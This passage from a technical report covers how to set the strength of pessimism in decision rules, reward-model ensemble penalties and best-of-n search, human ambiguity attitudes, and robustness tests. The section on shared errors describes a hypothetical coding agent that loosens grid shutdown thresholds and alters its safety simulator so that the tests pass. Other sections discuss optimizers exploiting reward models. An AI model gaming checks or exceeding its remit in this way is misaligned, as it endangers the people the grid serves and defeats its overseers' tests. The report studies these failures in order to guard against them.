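| 0.5 | 1 | −1.20 | −2.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −1.60 | −6.00 | 1.21 |

At β = 0.25 the penalty makes J −6, although no member's score is below −2. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure with a ten-member ensemble in which two members flag a suspicious response. They still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because the exact formula is biased upwards when it has few scores and is very sensitive to a single low one.

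The variance is hard to estimate too. With five members, its relative error is √(2/4), or about 71%, and cutting that to 10% would take about 200 members. These errors matter more when an optimizer chooses among the responses. If 512 responses are all equally uncertain and the members' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, about nine of the responses will have an estimated variance below a tenth of the true one. Those responses receive little penalty, so the optimizer is more likely to pick them.

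The default also requires a calibrated ensemble, one whose variance matches the size of its real errors. If the real error variance is four times as large, the default is four times too weak. Hahami and colleagues suspect that a tuned λ partly makes up for poor calibration, which would explain why the values that work differ from 1/(2β).

Several groups have tried to improve the uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty, and reports that most earlier studies adopted one without comparing it with others. The size and initial weights of the underlying model mattered most, and starting from a model already tuned to predict preferences helped. The framework puts an interval around each score, extending on either side by the uncertainty estimate times an adjustable factor. Its calibration measure counts an error only when the true preference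 rate falls outside the interval, so a large enough factor easily gives a good result. A second measure rewards intervals narrow enough to predict preferences confidently and correctly, and *RewardUQ* sets its trade-off parameter to 0.2 as a balance. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates the uncertainty with conformal prediction, which sets the width of intervals from errors on held-out data, and uses the calibrated uncertainty to reweight the training signal. It reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets. However, the usual held-out data can't reveal errors on outputs that only a strong optimizer would produce.

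*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalizing the language model during training for the gap between its own confidence in an answer and whether the answer is right. The penalty needs correct answers, which open-ended tasks usually lack, and the proposed substitutes include ensemble disagreement, which brings back the shared errors. The proposed penalty uses the absolute gap, so a model that is right 70% of the time minimizes its average penalty by reporting 100% confidence. It would instead report 70% if the penalty used the squared gap, known as the Brier score, which Hahami and colleagues recommend for reward models.

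### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a different penalty that does not require an ensemble. They train a small network to reproduce some of a reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network makes larger errors on responses unlike those it learned from, so its squared error can measure how unfamiliar a response is. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward, as in a lower confidence bound.

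The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and drew up to 512 responses to each question. The true reward was whether the answer was correct. The experiments put the reward and the penalty on the same scale and varied the weight on the penalty from 0 (only the reward model) to 1 (only the penalty). The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Weight on the penalty | Best accuracy at any n (%) | Accuracy at n = 512 (%) |
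|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| 0.6 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| 0.8 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 79.8 |

At 512 responses, a weight of 0.8 gains almost ten points over no penalty. A designer could get much of this gain without a penalty by drawing fewer responses. The reward model alone reaches 78.9% at its best n, and the gain over that is 3.2 points. Part of the improvement seems to come from formatting. The questions required the final answer in a particular form, but the reward model often preferred long explanations that ignored it. The penalty removed many of these because they looked unfamiliar.

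Yu and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need careful tuning, and the GSM8K results support this for any weight of 0.6 or more. But the network learned only from responses to GSM8K questions, and the best weight changed on harder tasks.

| Selection by | MATH-500, best n (%) | MATH-500, n = 512 (%) | BIG-Bench Hard, best n (%) | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
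| Reward model and penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics, adding the reward model to the penalty halves the final accuracy. The best of the three weights tested is 1, which ignores the reward model. A mixture that worked on GSM8K would have done much better here than the reward model alone, but much worse than the penalty alone.

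Their theoretical analysis helps explain why no weight suits every task. In a simplified linear model, the reward model scores some features of a response correctly, but its score also depends on features unrelated to quality. The method provably beats plain best-of-n when λ is proportional to how strongly the score depends on these irrelevant features. Measuring that dependence requires knowing which features are irrelevant, or having true rewards to compare with.

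The choice of uncertainty measure matters as much as its weight. When the network learned to reproduce random features instead of the reward model's own, the best accuracy at 512 responses was 74.9%. Networks that copied the reward model's features more accurately were worse at spotting unusual responses, because they also copied the features of those responses well.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses two penalties with separately adjustable strengths, one for disagreement within an ensemble and one for disagreement between human raters. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated grid worlds and robot-control tasks. The raters in these tests were simulated, and the analysis assumes that the reward is never far wrong where both kinds of uncertainty are low. The lists and long summaries that every member of Eisenstein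 and colleagues' ensembles scored highly violate that assumption.

### Limiting the search instead

Limiting the search can also serve as a form of pessimism, since a system that considers fewer responses finds fewer that the reward model overrates. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under fairly general conditions, which cover best-of-n, average true reward changes direction at most once as the search gets stronger. It may only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores to find the search strength at which the true reward stops improving.

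A made-up example shows how sensitive the best strength is to errors among the highest proxy scores. Suppose that a response at percentile u of the proxy scores, from 0 to 1, has an average true value of u − c·u¹⁰. The second term is tiny except near the top, where high scores overstate quality. If we pick the response with the highest proxy score out of n, its average true value is n/(n + 1) − c·n/(n + 10). The best n is 3 if c is 1, 6 if c is 0.5, and 21 if c is 0.2. If c is 0.1, the average true value keeps rising with n. The designer therefore needs accurate true scores for the responses with the highest proxy scores.

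Khalaf and colleagues list the need for true scores as a main limitation. They suggest calibrating once against a language model judge or a stronger reward model that is too expensive to run all the time.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask instead how much search a given amount of preference data justifies. In their model, the true values of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can gain more than σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))) on average, so a budget much beyond ln(pM) is wasted. This is an attractive way to set the strength because the designer knows M. The justified budget grows slowly with more data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only roughly doubles ln M.

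The matching guarantee ends earlier, at about ln(p√M). If p is 1% and M is 300,000, the useful budget ends between 1.7 and 8.0 units of divergence, which for best-of-n is between 14 and about 8,000 responses. p is also hard to know. In the theory, the proxy is a correct posterior mean, which is each response's average true value given the data. As with shrinkage, an optimizer can't exploit such a proxy, so a larger budget never lowers true quality. The risk from searching too hard therefore comes from the ways a real reward model differs from a correct posterior mean.

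Their experiments support the growth rate. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the highest achievable gold score grew in line with √(ln M). To find that score for each proxy, however, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and checked each against the gold model.

### Tuning without a true reward

Every tuned value in these experiments comes from a gold model, a simulated reward or an answer key. A designer with an uncertain objective has none of these and needs a substitute.

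A stronger model can serve as the judge instead, but it may make the same mistakes as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their outputs with two models, only one of which had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles. They detected more reward hacking with the other model, so tuning λ against the judge that shared the ensembles' data would have favoured too little pessimism.

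Human judgement of the optimized outputs is better evidence, if people can recognize good outputs. On GSM8K, about 300 graded answers per setting would usually be enough to tell a weight of 0 from a weight of 0.8 (81.0% against 71.2%). Telling 0.8 from 1 would take about 17,000, though comparing answers to the same questions would reduce that. A modest number of graded answers can therefore identify a range of reasonable weights but not a single best one. The result also applies only to the task, reward model and search strength tested, as the results on BIG-Bench Hard show.

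Tuning λ is least helpful when the ensemble members represent different objectives. The ensemble members in Coste et al. all estimate one objective from one dataset, so their disagreement is mostly noise. H1 and H3 in the running example disagree about what is valuable, so true scores, and answers to questions that separate the two, would be better used to update the credences than to adjust λ.

A tuned λ also differs from pessimism. Experiments like these keep the λ that gives the highest average true reward, so they apply the expected value rule, and the penalty only corrects scores that are too high. A designer who wants to give the worst case more weight than its probability has to raise λ above the tuned value, and she can't use the average on a test set to decide how far. She could instead tune for the average true reward over the worst 5% of outputs, but she would have to justify choosing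 5%.

Rare failures make the gap larger. Suppose one output in 10,000 causes a loss of 200 points, and a strong penalty would prevent all such failures but lower average quality by 0.05 points. The failures lower average quality by only 0.02 points, so a designer who tunes for average quality would reject the penalty even with perfect information. In practice the designer would probably never see the trade-off, because a test set of 1,000 outputs would contain no failures about 90% of the time.

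## Setting the strength from measured human attitudes to ambiguity

Testing a decision rule against a true reward cannot determine how much extra weight the worst case deserves, so a designer might base that weight on the attitudes of the people the system serves. Economists have measured how much people will give up to avoid unknown probabilities, and a decision rule could be set to give up the same amount. These measurements are fairly easy to convert into values of α and ε, but the resulting rule is less cautious than the term "ambiguity aversion" suggests.

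### Matching probabilities and two indices

An urn holds black and yellow balls in unknown proportions. A person can either win €20 if a ball drawn from it is black, or take a lottery that pays €20 with a known probability. Her matching probability for black is the known probability at which she is indifferent between the two. Because the prize is the same either way, her feelings about money and ordinary risk largely cancel out. If her matching probabilities for black and yellow are both 0.4, they add up to 0.8. They would add up to 1 for someone who treats unknown odds like known ones, since one of the two colours is certain to come up.

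It is reasonable to assume that a person thinks an urn's two colours are equally likely, but nobody else knows her credences about real events. The economist Aurélien Baillon and co-authors avoided this problem by asking about each event and its opposite. If a matching probability is a + b × credence, the two matching probabilities add up to 2a + b, whatever the person believes about the event.

*The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025) used this method on 2,177 Dutch adults in six survey rounds between 2018 and 2021. Most of the bets concerned the value, six months later, of €1,000 invested in the Amsterdam stock index. Each person chose between a bet on an event and a lottery with even odds, and the researchers then raised or lowered the lottery's odds depending on the answer. Three or four such choices narrowed down each matching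 probability. The averages were as follows.

| Value after six months | Matching probability of the event | Matching probability of its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Above €1,100 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Below €950 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Between €950 and €1,100 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Sum | 1.28 | 1.50 |

Two indices summarize these numbers.

1. An event and its opposite have matching probabilities that average 1.28/3 + 1.50/3 = 0.927 together. The aversion index is half the shortfall from 1, or about 0.037. It is zero for a neutral person and negative for someone who likes unknown odds.
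2. For a neutral person, the three opposites would add up to 2 and the three events to 1, a difference of 1. Here the difference is 0.22. The insensitivity index is the missing part, 0.78. It measures how little a person's choices respond to differences in likelihood.

Some of the raw valuations are mistaken. On average, people valued the bet on a result between €950 and €1,100 at 0.56 and the bet on any result up to €1,100 at 0.52, although the second bet wins whenever the first does. They made errors of this kind in 14% of the comparisons where one was possible, and in a typical round 55% of people made at least one. Von Gaudecker and colleagues therefore fitted a model that allows for random errors, which gives an average aversion index of 0.034 and an average insensitivity index of 0.58.

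### The typical pattern and the spread around it

At the median values of the two indices, 0.028 and 0.6, a person values a bet on an event she thinks has a 25% chance as much as a lottery with a 37% chance of winning. A 50% event is worth a 47% lottery, and a 75% event is worth a 57% lottery. She seeks ambiguity about unlikely gains and avoids it about likely ones. Earlier experiments, many collected in Trautmann and van de Kuilen's survey *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), mostly found the same pattern, as did Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker with Ellsberg urns in a representative sample of the Dutch population. For losses the pattern tends to reverse, so people avoid ambiguity about unlikely losses and tolerate or even seek it about likely ones.

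The largest international comparison supports only part of this. L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the Charts*, ran the same experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries. The students stated the sure amounts they would accept in place of bets on two urns, each holding eight numbered balls. One urn held the numbers 1 to 8, and in the other some numbers could be missing and others repeated. For a prize of €20, students would accept on average about €1.66 less in place of the bet on the unknown urn. They were averse to ambiguity about gains in every country. Aversion was less than half as strong for losses, and it was strongest for unlikely losses, as in earlier work. But students showed little sign of seeking ambiguity when a gain was unlikely. L'Haridon and colleagues suggest that this is because they never presented the two urns side by side, since direct comparison is known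 to strengthen attitudes to ambiguity. They also cite a study in which ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains appeared only after the researchers doubled the stakes.

The variation between people was much harder to explain than the variation between countries. The best model, which used characteristics such as sex, age and field of study, explained about 3% of the differences between individuals. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker explained about 5%. The features of the bets explained 19% of the remaining variation for gains and about 10% for losses, whereas the same kind of model explained roughly three quarters when the odds were known. L'Haridon and colleagues treat most of the rest as noise.

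Ambiguity aversion appears to be a real trait in the Dutch data, although individual measurements are noisy. A person's aversion index in one round had a correlation of only 0.25 with their index in a later round, but the relationship was close to one for one after correcting for measurement error. Aversion also carried over from the stock market to bets on winter temperatures. The researchers sorted people into four groups, each with 20% to 30% of the sample: one nearly neutral, one averse, one slightly ambiguity-seeking, and one whose choices were too erratic to reveal much about their attitudes. The averse group held the least in risky assets and the nearly neutral group held the most, even after adjusting for wealth and risk aversion.

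A single survey still measures one person's ambiguity aversion poorly. If errors are independent between rounds, a correlation of 0.25 means that only a quarter of the variation in measured aversion reflects stable differences between people. Averaging about twelve rounds per person would raise that share to 80%.

### Converting the indices into α, ε and θ

The straight-line model of matching probabilities is the same as a rule from earlier in the report, alpha-maxmin applied to an ε-contaminated set. A bet that scores 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses has the value

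(1 − ε) × credence + ε × (1 − α).

Matching this with a + b × credence gives ε equal to the insensitivity index and α equal to one half plus the ratio of the aversion index to the insensitivity index. The median values give an ε of 0.6 and an α of about 0.55. Other pairs of α and credal set would fit the same choices, so this description is convenient but not unique.

Dembo and colleagues reached a similar α with a different method. They analysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices about how to divide a budget among three assets. One asset paid off with a known probability of one third, and the odds of the other two were unknown. The best-fitting α was on average just above one half, the value at which alpha-maxmin reduces to expected utility in that setting. But alpha-maxmin fitted better for only 43% of the subjects, while a model with a single set of probabilities fitted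 better for 45%. The researchers caution against using any one model for everybody.

The next table uses the Dutch figures to show what people with different attitudes to ambiguity would choose in the running example. It keeps ε at 0.6 and varies only the aversion index. The last column adds action G, which scores 400 under H2 and −100 under the other two hypotheses.

| Position in the sample | Aversion index | Implied α | Choice among A, B, C and D | Choice if G is available |
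|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −0.22 | 0.13 | A | G |
| 25th percentile | −0.057 | 0.41 | B | G |
| Median | 0.028 | 0.55 | B | G |
| 75th percentile | 0.13 | 0.72 | C | G |
| 95th percentile | 0.30 | 1.00 | C | C |

Even a person more ambiguity-averse than three quarters of the sample would choose G, although G has a 70% chance of losing 100 points. With ε = 0.6 and α = 0.72, the best-case hypothesis still gets a weight of 0.17 on top of its ordinary share. An optimizer that copied typical human attitudes would therefore keep alpha-maxmin's flaw of favoring actions like G.

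Estimates for the smooth model are harder to use. The economist David Ahn and co-authors, who ran the experiment that Dembo and colleagues analysed, fitted a smooth specification to each subject. The estimates varied widely, and the coefficient can't be interpreted without the utility scale. The Dutch median can still be converted to a value of θ. Someone who values an even chance with unknown odds as much as a lottery with a 47.2% chance of winning behaves, for that bet, as if θ were about 4.5 times the value of the prize. The prize was €20, so a designer has to decide how many points €20 is worth in her table. If it is worth between about 6 and 285 points, the exponential rule picks B. It picks C below that range and A above it. No positive θ can reproduce the median person's liking for unlikely gains, because the exponential rule never values a bet above its average.

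The form of the rule is uncertain too. Alpha-maxmin and the smooth model make different predictions about mixing bets. Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018), in *Discriminating between Models of Ambiguity Attitude*, tested these predictions and found more support for the smooth model among people who were sensitive to ambiguity. Other experiments have found that the same person may avoid ambiguity from an unfamiliar source and seek it from a familiar one. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2019), in *Boolean Representations of Preferences under Ambiguity*, prove that alpha-maxmin cannot represent this switch, since its α is either above or below one half.

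### Preference or mistake

A designer has little reason to copy a measured attitude to ambiguity if it reflects a mistake in combining probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an urn of ten balls holds two red balls or eight. The chance of drawing red is exactly one half, so the bet is not ambiguous. Yet some people value it less than a bet on an urn known to hold five red balls out of ten. In 2007, Yoram Halevy asked people to value bets on four urns, one with known odds, one with unknown odds and two whose contents depended on a lottery. Cubitt and colleagues report that the people in his study who disliked unknown odds were very often the ones who failed to combine the two stages of a lottery correctly.

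If ambiguity aversion is only a failure to multiply probabilities, an AI system has no use for it. But Halevy's result is an association, and people could instead be treating a two-stage lottery as if its odds were unknown. *Words or Numbers?* (2025), a paper on how the wording of uncertainty affects decisions, cites a 2024 experiment that is evidence against the first explanation. An intervention designed to reduce people's dislike of two-stage lotteries had no effect on their ambiguity aversion.

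In the Dutch sample, the nearly neutral group was the most educated and had the best numerical skills, which fits the idea that some ambiguity aversion comes from difficulty with numbers. But many of the people Ellsberg questioned stood by their choices after he explained the contradiction, so not every case is a careless mistake. Whether such a choice can be rational is a separate dispute that surveys can't settle.

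Measured attitudes to ambiguity also depend on how subjects are paid. Researchers often pay for one decision picked at random, which lets a clever subject hedge one ambiguous bet against another. Dembo and colleagues cite an experiment by Baillon, Halevy and Li in which this method roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion. The problem is whether ambiguity aversion is a preference at all. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* (2024) notes that economists already use the concept to explain financial puzzles and to promote policies. A designer who copied a measured α would likewise be moving from describing behaviour to recommending it.

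### Attitudes already present in language models

A developer could let the attitude to ambiguity emerge from training instead of setting it, but the attitudes that emerge do not match people's well. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance and a bet with unknown odds. It reports near-complete ambiguity aversion, far beyond what people show. With known probabilities, the same model followed expected value almost exactly when it reasoned before answering, so a designer cannot infer a model's attitude to ambiguity from its attitude to risk.

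That result does not show how strong the aversion is. The two bets had equal expected value, so even a slight preference for known odds, or a habit of breaking ties that way, would make the model choose the known bet every time. Offering the model a known 45% lottery and then a 40% one would measure the strength.

Most of the recent work on language models concerns risk. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. GPT-4.1 switched to the sure amount at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which counts as neutral on the paper's scale. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other newest models. Showing it all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved its switching point by about 1.5 tokens, but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol.

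Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested on an investment task, but the estimates shifted when they changed the prompt in ways that should not have mattered. Older models sometimes resembled people more than newer ones did. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put six questions about preferences, including one based on Ellsberg's, to several families of models. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question, and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible. Telling a model to think like a rational investor who maximizes expected utility made its answers modestly less human.

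Buchanan and Foster also showed that fine-tuning, a further round of training, can give a model a chosen attitude to risk. If fine-tuning can do the same for ambiguity, choosing the attitude will be harder than training a model to have it.

### Whose caution to copy

The best argument for copying human attitudes is that the system acts for people. A financial adviser who ignores a client's dislike of unknown odds substitutes his own taste for hers, and the same complaint would apply to an AI system that did this. Mikaelson and colleagues make this case for risk, arguing that an agent is best aligned when its attitude fits its users' goals. The designer also has to use some number, and others can at least check a figure from thousands of people. The Dutch data suggest that this figure reflects a lasting trait that predicts how people invest.

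The argument against using these measurements is that the experiments concern doubt about the odds of winning a prize whose value is clear, while the designer in the running example doubts what is valuable. Measuring a matching probability for H3 would require paying a prize if H3 turned out to be right, and nobody will ever be able to confirm that. The nearest bet that could be settled is probably one on whether the user will approve of a given outcome a year later, but no result described here comes from such a bet. The stakes also differ greatly, and the evidence that attitudes change when stakes merely double makes it risky to apply a number from a €20 prize to an action that could do serious harm.

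The right strength depends on whose attitude the designer wants to copy. The population average is the easiest to obtain. It is also the hardest to defend, because it is close to neutral partly as a result of averse and ambiguity-seeking attitudes cancelling out, and a system that used it would be too bold for averse people and too timid for ambiguity-seeking people. It makes more sense for decisions that affect everyone at once, where some compromise is unavoidable.

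For a personal assistant, the natural choice is to match the user's own attitude to ambiguity. The designer would have to measure it many times, and somebody in the erratic group may have no stable attitude. The user's attitude is also no longer a sufficient basis when the consequences fall on other people, who may be more cautious than the user.

A third possibility is to copy the attitude that a person endorses after seeing what it implies. Almost anyone who is shown that she valued a narrow bet above a broader one that always pays when the narrow one does will want to correct her valuation. Many people will stand by their choices after being shown that they fit Ellsberg's pattern. It is harder to predict what people would say about insensitivity, which accounts for most of the median person's departure from expected value. Many would probably reject it if shown that it leads to G, and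 keep only their dislike of unknown odds.

Removing the extra weight on the best case changes the rule a good deal. If the median person still values an even chance with unknown odds like a 47.2% lottery but gives the best case no extra weight, her α is 1 and her ε is 0.056, so her rule is the plain mixture of expected value and maximin. It scores B at 45.1, G at 41.6, A at 37.9 and C at 28.5, so she chooses B. Anyone whose rule kept only ambiguity aversion would also choose B if their aversion index were between about 0.008 and 0.17, a range that includes both the median and the 75th percentile of the Dutch sample.

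## Testing a chosen rule before relying on it

A designer who has chosen a pessimism strength using a confidence level, an experiment or a survey can test it before the system acts. Most of the tests need only the decision table, but finding errors that all the hypotheses share requires evidence from outside the table.

| Check | Rules it applies to | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep the parameter | Every rule with a pessimism strength | The choice switches close to the chosen value |
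| Change the units | The exponential rule and variance penalties | The value of θ or λ comes from a task with a different scale |
| Add a far-fetched hypothesis | Mainly rules that use the single worst value | The system becomes bolder or stops acting |
| Look for shared errors | Every rule, including expected value | Outside evidence contradicts a score on which all the hypotheses agree |
| Measure the price of caution | Every cautious rule, including maximin | A large, likely loss buys protection against a small or very unlikely one |

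Duplicating a hypothesis, which changes the choices of ordered weighted averaging, is another quick test.

### Sweeping the parameter

A sweep recalculates the choice at many values of the parameter and records where it switches. In the running example, the mixture of expected value and maximin picks B for ε between 0.016 and 0.33. If a designer has chosen ε = 0.1, that value could be too low by a factor of three or too high by a factor of six, and the system would still do B. If she has chosen 0.02, lowering it by a fifth is enough to make the system do A.

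The test should also vary parameters together. Suppose she applies alpha-maxmin to the contaminated set with α = 0.35 and ε = 0.1, which picks B. Lowering only α to 0.32 or only ε to 0.085 still gives B, but lowering both to those values gives A.

*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied two penalty weights in a training objective, keeping them equal to each other, and the results contain a clear warning sign. The weights may not measure pessimism. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on three simulated tasks.

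| Task | Weight 1 | Weight 2.5 | Weight 10 | Weight 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 93.8 | 92.5 | 13.0 | 0.2 |
| Scene | 71.5 | 93.2 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| Puzzle | 59.5 | 93.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Of the values tested, only 2.5 works well on all three tasks. The sweep tried nothing between 2.5 and 10, so the range of good values could be wider. But a designer who copied 10 from another task would get a system that almost always fails.

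Other methods are less sensitive to their settings. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports good performance over a broad range of pessimism coefficients, with worse results only at the extremes. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports stable results for coefficients from 0.6 to 1.2, but only on one simulated walking task. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score changed by at most 2.7 points across all the settings tried. That sweep changed one parameter at a time, and the average hides larger changes on individual tasks. Lowering the constant that limits the uncertainty estimate from 1.5 to 0.5 reduced the average by 2.1 points and one task's score by 5.5,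 though the 5.5-point drop is within the noise between runs.

A value that is stable on one task may also not suit others. *UNIQ* (2026) set its pessimism coefficient by hand, to 0 on two datasets and 0.5 on seven others. Its main goal for future work is a coefficient that adapts to each situation.

All of these researchers could measure how well the system really did. A designer with an uncertain objective can only record which action the rule picks, so a wide band means that the exact number hardly matters for this table, not that B is a good action. She should also repeat the sweep after correcting the estimates for the optimizer's curse.

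### Changing the units

Doubling every value in the table changes nothing about the actions, so it shouldn't change the choice. The exponential rule depends on each value divided by θ, so θ has to double as well. Strzalecki proved more generally that, with the same credences, multiplying all the values by a positive number leaves a person's preferences unchanged only if θ is multiplied by the same number.

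In the doubled table, the rule switches between A and B at a θ of about 2,540 instead of 1,270, and between B and C at about 50 instead of 25. A designer who had chosen θ = 40 and forgot to adjust it would see the rule switch from B to C.

| Parameter | Value needed after doubling every score |
|---|---|
| θ in the exponential rule | Twice as large |
| λ on a variance | Half as large |
| λ on a standard deviation | Unchanged |
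| α, ε, and the share τ in conditional value at risk | Unchanged |
| Radius in KL divergence | Unchanged |

Even when two models measure value in the same units, a θ chosen for one may not suit the other. For example, in QuantEcon's two models of economic growth, a detection error rate of 10% gave a θ of about 6.0 for permanent shocks and 1.2 for fading ones. Using 6.0 in the model with fading shocks would raise the error rate to about 40%, so the rule would guard only against worst cases very close to the reference model. Using 1.2 in the model with permanent shocks would push the rate below one in a billion, so the rule would guard against a worst case that the data had already ruled out. In the 2009 paper behind QuantEcon's lecture, Barillas, Hansen and Sargent found that fixing the error rate instead of θ gives nearly identical asset prices in both models.

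*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) models a person who has a separate multiplier rule for each possible value of an unknown quantity. It proves that the penalty is the same in all of these rules exactly when her preferences satisfy an additional axiom, so a constant penalty is an extra assumption. A designer who uses one θ for every task makes a similar assumption and should be able to defend it.

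### Adding a far-fetched hypothesis

Suppose somebody adds a hypothesis H4 with a credence of 0.001, under which A, B and C all score −1,000 and doing nothing (D) scores 0. The other credences shrink slightly so that the total stays at 1. The expected values become 50.9 for A, 48.0 for B, 28.0 for C and 0 for D, so the expected value rule still picks A.

Under the mixture rule, A now scores 50.9 − 1,050.9ε, which is positive for ε below about 0.048. The rule picks A below that value and D above it, and never picks B or C. Oddly, at ε = 0.03, adding a possible disaster moves the system from B to the bolder A. At ε = 0.1, the system stops acting.

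The reason is that the difference between two actions' scores under this rule is

(1 − ε) × (difference in expected value) + ε × (difference in worst value).

When A, B and C share the same worst value, the last term is zero and the rule ranks them by expected value alone. H3 was the reason to prefer B to A, but it gets no extra weight now that it is no longer the worst case. Even if the options' worst values differ, the rule chooses B again only if A scores at least about 61 points below B under H4.

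Multiplier preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle, which rules out this behaviour. H4 adds the same amount, 0.001 × e^(1,000/θ), to the average of exponentials for each of the three actions, so it cannot change their order at any θ, only how they compare with doing nothing.

| Rule | Choices without H4 | Choices with H4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | A for ε below 0.016, B up to 0.33, then C | A for ε below 0.048, then D |
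| Hurwicz's rule | A for α below 0.18, B up to 0.43, then C | A for α below 0.09, then D |
| Exponential rule | A for θ above 1,270, B down to 25, then C | A for θ above 1,270, B down to 184, then D |
| Conditional value at risk | A for τ above 0.925, B down to 0.3, then C | A for τ above 0.925, B down to 0.3, C down to 0.05, then D |

The exponential rule still chooses B over a sevenfold range of θ, but it also switches to inaction at θ = 100, where it chose B before. Conditional value at risk does best here because it can't multiply H4's credence by more than 1/τ. Limiting the KL divergence to 0.04 also preserves the choice of B, which scores about 28, compared with 20 for A and 9 for C.

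The designer should then test the reverse case by adding H5, also with a credence of 0.001, under which doing nothing scores −1,000 and A, B and C score 0. This might happen if the system were running something that needs constant attention. All four actions now have a worst value of −1,000, so the mixture picks A for every ε below 1. Under the exponential rule, H4 and H5 cancel out and the original choices return. The mixture could therefore pick the boldest action or no action, depending on which remote disasters someone happened to list.

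Learned reward models can cause the same problem, since a very low score from one ensemble member has the same effect as H4. Hahami and colleagues suggest quantile-based penalties, such as conditional value at risk, when extreme scores make the exponential formula unstable.

### Errors shared by every hypothesis

Suppose all three hypotheses overrate B by 30 points. Every rule described so far that gives each action a score would then score B 30 points too high, whatever its pessimism strength. At θ = 100, the exponential rule gives B 45.7 and C 29.0. B's correct score is 15.7, so C would have been the better choice by the rule's own standard. The sweep would not reveal this error, because the rule still picks B for any θ between 25 and 1,270.

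Marklund and colleagues describe how such an error could arise. A coding agent manages software for an energy grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings pass a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes would score highly under any value hypothesis built from outage counts and test results, so no weighting of such hypotheses would reveal the danger.

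Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a shared error can't be found from the scores alone. If every judge gives a response 8, its true quality could be 8 with no error or 3 with a shared error of 5. The scores and the disagreement between judges are the same in both cases.

They also work out how much a panel of correlated judges is worth. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average is as large as that of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than two. The panel's true worth may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose random mistakes look exactly like errors the whole panel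 shares.

In one comparison of rules, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was correct on 44 of the problems. Picking the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer on 12 problems. Picking by the minimum score or penalizing disagreement each gave 13, and using only the best judge gave 9. None of the cautious rules came close to 44, so choosing a different rule helped little in this test. The differences are too small to separate the rules, and the result is hard to generalize because the model was weak.

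Evidence that was not used to build the hypotheses can reveal an error they share, when it is gathered on the actions the rule selects. Mathematics answers can be checked exactly. For other tasks, a designer might ask people to examine the results or use a judge from a different source, as Eisenstein and colleagues did when they looked for reward hacking. However, outside judges are unreliable on open-ended questions. Afrin and Shihab compared two of them and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to disagree about which answers were better.

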